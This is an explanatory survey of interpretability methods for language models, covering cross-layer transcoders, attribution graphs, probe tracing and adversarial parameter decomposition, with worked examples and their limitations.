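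Several latents jointly affect a typical MLP neuron, so a researcher can't follow each latent through the MLP on its own. The most influential latent at such a neuron supplied only about 30% of the total size of the latents' inputs. When the researchers kept only the most influential latent at each neuron in a middle layer, they preserved just 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered. Because the MLP is nonlinear, two inputs that are each too weak to activate a neuron may activate it together.

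Adding a training penalty on the less influential latents raised the figure from 10% to 63%. Like masking, the penalty changed the dictionary, not the language model, so the increase does not show that the model's own features interact less. The full reconstruction was also much worse in deeper layers. On a scale where 1 means no loss of performance and 0 is as bad as deleting the layer's MLP output, it scored above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last.

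## Tracing one prediction through all layers

Crosscoder latents mix inside a network's MLPs, so some researchers have replaced the MLPs with a simpler substitute whose features connect directly to one another. Others have kept the network's original weights and split them into small parts.

### Features that write to every later layer

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the transcoder, a substitute for a single MLP layer. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output from a few active latents, which researchers usually call features. An SAE, by contrast, reconstructs the same activations it takes as input.

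Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to all layers with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT has a separate set of features for each layer l, which read the state x_l there:

a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A feature can then write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, so the prediction for layer l is a sum over all layers up to l:

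ŷ_l = W_dec,1→l a_1 + W_dec,2→l a_2 + ... + W_dec,l→l a_l

In a three-layer network, the CLT predicts the third MLP's output from features of all three layers, but the first MLP's output from first-layer features only. A first-layer feature has three directions, one for each MLP output it helps to predict, but only one activation per token. A single CLT feature can therefore represent something that several MLPs build jointly.

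The training loss has the same two parts as a crosscoder's, a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an average of 88 active features per token and a normalised error of about 11.5%, compared with 235 features and about 21.7% for the largest Haiku CLT.

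CLTs have so many directions that training them takes a lot of computation and storage. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a state of 2,048 numbers. By the formulas above, that CLT has about 20 billion weights, compared with about 1 billion in the model it describes. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to around 4.

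### How often the substitute gives the same answer

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the CLT's predictions and left attention running as usual. This replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, a figure that Barez and colleagues still cite in their 2026 survey. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also compound because each feature reads a state that earlier substitutions have distorted. Replacement models that used a separate transcoder for each layer matched the original less often.

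The match rate depends heavily on the prompts and the model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts chosen for that study. In image transformers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found little difference between CLTs and single-layer transcoders. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced only late layers but did worse when they replaced every layer at every position.

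### Building the graph

A substitute that often gives a different answer cannot explain the original's predictions on its own, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the true output of every MLP, and add the difference between that output and the CLT's prediction at each layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the scale factors used in normalisation. The corrected version then reproduces the original's output exactly. This is not evidence that the features are right, because the corrections make up for whatever the features missed.

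The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. Everything that happens between one feature and the next is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition, so the researchers can draw it as an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likely next tokens. The strength of the edge from a source s to a target t is

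edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum over all direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. It excludes routes that pass through another feature, which have their own edges.

A target's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold is applied. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 3. One earlier feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so its edge is 3. Another has an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.25, so its edge is −1. An error node contributes 2. The total is 3 − 1 + 2 = 4, which is above the threshold, so the feature activates with that value. Researchers can trace the prediction further back through the two earlier features, but not through the error node, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

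Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node, scale them to add up to 1, and multiply these shares along every path to the output. If feature P supplies 60% of the input to a logit and feature Q supplies half of the input to P, Q's influence through P is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A node's total influence is the sum over all its paths, and they delete the nodes and edges with the least influence. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand, such as three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts.

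### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete "36+59=" with 95 without writing out any steps. In the attribution graph, the calculation splits into paths of different precision. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination of last digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path approximates the sum and activates a feature for sums near 92. Late in the network, the paths combine to activate features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of the right answer.

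The step that recognises "a 6 and a 9" looks like a detour, but some intermediate step is necessary. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly gets one contribution from each, so its input has the form f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y). It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not equal 5. This means no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The same argument applies to single neurons. Here, some of the model's layers must build on the results of earlier ones, which would be unnecessary if the model averaged many independent attempts at the answer.

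The graph describes the corrected substitute, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it on the original model by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path but mostly left the rough-size path alone, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation into two paths well, but the graph did not predict the exact wrong answers.

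The 18-layer model also uses more than one path to recall a simple fact. It completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features for "plays" and "sport" raise the logits of sports in general, while features for Jordan raise "basketball" and lower "football". Suppressing either group had a large effect on the answer and a much smaller effect on the other group. A search for a single place that stores Jordan's sport would miss the path that raises the logits of sports in general.

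### A word the model has not written yet

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced a prediction that depends on a word missing from the prompt. After an example about a biologist, the prompt continues "Someone who handles financial records is". Qwen-3 14B predicts "an", which fits the word "accountant". They used a separate transcoder for each layer. In their graph, the description activates features for accountants. These activate features for saying "a" or "an", which raise the logit of "an".

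They tested these features in Qwen-3 models of five sizes. Setting the features for the upcoming word to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the models choose "a", the more common article, by default.

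Most of the accountant features' influence on the logit of "an" ran through later features. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the accountant features again while holding all the other features fixed, so that only their direct contribution could change. The effects were much weaker than before.

### Where the graph stops

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can show which information moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph attributes the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model found that word by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature marking option B as correct, but doesn't show how the model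 recognised 1945 as the answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

Error nodes also leave gaps. In one example graph, only 61% of the influence on the output came from paths that led all the way back to the prompt, compared with 37% for separate single-layer transcoders on the same prompt. The gaps are larger for unusual text. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though suppressing a feature can affect the output. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name switches them off.

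Interventions support the graphs over short distances. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the original and in the corrected substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The tests in the worked examples were fairly lenient, because the researchers kept attention fixed, changed whole groups of features together and reported the range of layers where the change had the largest effect.

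### Links that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature can write to much later layers, which makes graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduced these to features in layer 1. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn, which the CLT's graph left out. If the model computes its answer through this exchange, the shorter graph misrepresents the computation.

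In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) built a network by hand to test whether a CLT could miss a step they knew was there. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each true or false. The first layer computes whether exactly one of a and b is true, and does the same for c and d. The second layer uses those results to compute whether both conditions hold.

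They trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure to keep features inactive, the CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table: four of them detected the four input combinations that make the final answer true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The CLT's graph therefore has no connection between the layers, although in the real network the second layer depends on the first layer's results and cutting the connection breaks it.

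The training penalty encourages this because it depends on the combined length of all the directions a feature writes, joined into one long vector. A feature that writes a direction of length 1 to one layer has a combined length of 1. Writing another of length 1 to a second layer raises this only to √2, about 1.41, while activating a separate feature in the second layer would raise the total to 2. The crosscoder penalty adds the lengths layer by layer, so both options would total 2. However, a commenter who tried that kind of penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers.

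In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Lange and colleagues trained often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while the contribution from separate transcoders built up evenly with depth. The researchers describe this as indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true steps in these models. Separate transcoders are also an imperfect reference, because even a single-layer transcoder can learn a different mechanism from the network's own. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an example of this in a toy network that computes absolute values.

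### Neurons among the features

Researchers developed transcoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) reports that many transcoder features are nearly copies of neurons. The paper compares the directions that each feature reads and writes with those of every neuron in the same MLP. In 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, features that closely matched one neuron in both its read and write directions made up roughly half of all feature activations in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

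The other features were less reliable. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had about a million features, but only about 22,000 appeared in both members of a pair, and nearly half of those matched a neuron. They also compared how small changes in the input affected the transcoder and the real MLP. The full transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The neuron-like features alone scored about the same, and the rest scored about 0.05.

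This is good evidence that a feature can have a clear meaning even if the MLP doesn't compute it. But transcoder features did better than neurons on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. On a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red", several neurons with mixed meanings were active, and some transcoder features combined them into a cleaner "red".

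Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they calculated the fraction of its decoder vectors' total squared length that came from vectors writing to later layers. This fraction was generally above 0.8 for features unlike any neuron. In late layers, a distinct group of neuron-like features had fractions around 0.5.

They take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer links do not reflect the model's real computation. But a genuine feature that several layers build together would also match no single neuron and write to several layers. If it wrote equally to its own layer and four later ones, it would also have a ratio of 0.8. The measurement shows that CLT features rely heavily on later layers, but it can't distinguish features that skip steps in the model's computation from features that several layers build together.

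### What a probe responds to

A graph doesn't have to end at a next token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, published in August, used CLTs to trace the score of a linear probe:

score = θ · x_l

Here θ is the direction the probe learned for a concept. The score has the same form as a logit, so the same method can trace which features produced it.

The researchers trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. The average toxicity score rose most sharply at layer 22, but the graph attributes most of the signal to two features in the first layer. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to strong expletives and slurs. Some of the distance between these layers may come from the CLT, which tends to shift credit to early layers.

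Several probes also relied on properties of the dataset. The most informative sentiment feature was about equally active for positive and negative texts, so it probably detected the type of text. A reasoning feature responded to questions that offer two options, such as "formal or casual". A falsehood feature responded to place names, in a dataset where many false statements gave the wrong location for a city. The graphs make the warning from BERT more specific, because they identify which shortcut a successful probe may be using.

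Palit and colleagues then removed features that appeared in only one of two graphs, one traced from the probe's score and the other from the next token. For toxicity in Gemma, removing the features found only in the probe's graph reduced the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the token's graph changed the next token every time but lowered the average score only to 101.8.

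The paper concludes that the model represents a concept and chooses its next word by separate mechanisms. However, the paper's selection of features makes some separation likely, and removing the features found in both graphs also reduced the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed 38% of the tokens. The result also varied between concepts and models. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the next tokens in Gemma, but had almost no effect on the score in Llama 3.2 1B.

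### Splitting the network's own weights

Researchers led from the company Goodfire took a different approach in May 2026. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It splits each weight matrix of a network into simple pieces called subcomponents:

W = U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + ... + Δ

Each piece measures how much of one direction, V, its input contains, and outputs that amount along another direction, U. The matrix Δ holds whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and Δ always add up to the original weights. There can be more pieces than the original weight matrix has rows or columns.

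Matrices can be split in endless ways, most of which would explain nothing, so VPD looks for a split in which each prediction needs only a few pieces. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. During training, a piece with an importance of 0.2 may run at any strength from 0.2 to 1, and a piece with an importance of 1 must run at full strength. The whole network's final output probabilities should stay close to the original ones for any combination of strengths within those limits. A CLT, by contrast, learns to match the output of each MLP.

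There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses some random ones and some selected by an adversary, an optimisation procedure that adjusts the strengths, within the limits, to damage the output as much as possible. The adversary catches errors that a simpler test would miss. Suppose one piece adds 5 to some quantity and another subtracts 5. Switching both off changes nothing, so a test that removes all "unimportant" pieces together could wrongly label both as unimportant. The adversary can switch off just one of them and change the result by 5, so both must be counted as important.

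If either of two pieces is enough to produce the output, VPD needs to mark only one as important, because the output is then preserved whether or not the other runs. VPD can therefore presumably miss a backup, as can removing one layer at a time.

### What the split kept

Braun and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 were ever used. On average, 205 were important at each token. Making more subcomponents available did not increase the number used, whereas CLTs and single-layer transcoders tend to split broad features into narrower ones as they grow.

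The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. With all the subcomponents running but without Δ, the loss was 2.72. With only the important subcomponents, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had already reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training, so the gap of 0.2 to 0.3 is not small. The split was also only somewhat robust to the adversary. After the adversary had searched for damaging strengths for 20 steps, the output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but by these measures the split leaves a lot of the computation unexplained.

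VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for a given loss when each method used its standard training. That comparison favoured VPD, whose training target is the final output. When the methods had the same targets, VPD no longer consistently did better, though it depended less on the choice of target.

VPD's clearest advantage is that it also splits the attention weights. The model often attends to the previous token, and one head in its second layer does so most strongly. Braun and colleagues traced this to one subcomponent of the layer's query weights and one of its key weights, the two matrices that determine where the model attends. Both subcomponents act across several heads, so someone studying one head at a time would have seen only part of the mechanism. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other had little effect.

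### Six parts or 150

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Braun and colleagues built an attribution graph for this word and searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could predict it.

Without the adversary, six were enough. Four of them carry the information that "princess" is female from the first layer's MLP to the last layer's attention, which moves it to the position of "lost". The other two, in the third layer's MLP, respond to the verb and suggest that a pronoun may follow. These six alone raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, well above the original, and also worked for "The lady lost her crown".

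The explanation failed when the adversary could choose which of the remaining subcomponents to switch on, and the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When the search included the adversary, the graph needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The two paths were still the strongest, but the graph also needed other subcomponents to suppress competing words. Braun and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the research on finding small circuits, because a set of parts can be enough to produce an answer without being most of what the network uses to produce it.

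### Parts of a layer, joined by the whole network

Each VPD subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, such as the query weights of one attention part, so it does not span layers. The researchers developed a way to group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components, but rarely used it because the individual subcomponents were usually interpretable. VPD is a whole-network method because the final output constrains all the subcomponents together and the graphs connect them. A CLT feature, by contrast, can write to many layers, but training checks it against each layer's MLP output separately.

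| | CLT graph | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | Learned features replace them | Original weights, split into pieces |
| Attention patterns | Fixed at their values for the prompt | Computed from the split weights |
| Reach of one unit | Its own layer and all later ones | One weight matrix |
| Training target | Every MLP's output | The network's final output |
| What the units leave out | Error nodes, different for each prompt | Δ, the same for every prompt |
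| Largest model in these studies | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67 million parameters |

In a CLT graph, the edges into each feature add up exactly to its input, but the graph describes a substitute that may work differently from the model. VPD splits the model's own weights into pieces that add up to them exactly. The edges between these pieces are less certain, because Braun and colleagues calculate them from gradients, which measure the effect of small changes around one particular input. The MLPs and attention are still nonlinear, so an edge may not match the effect of switching a piece off completely.
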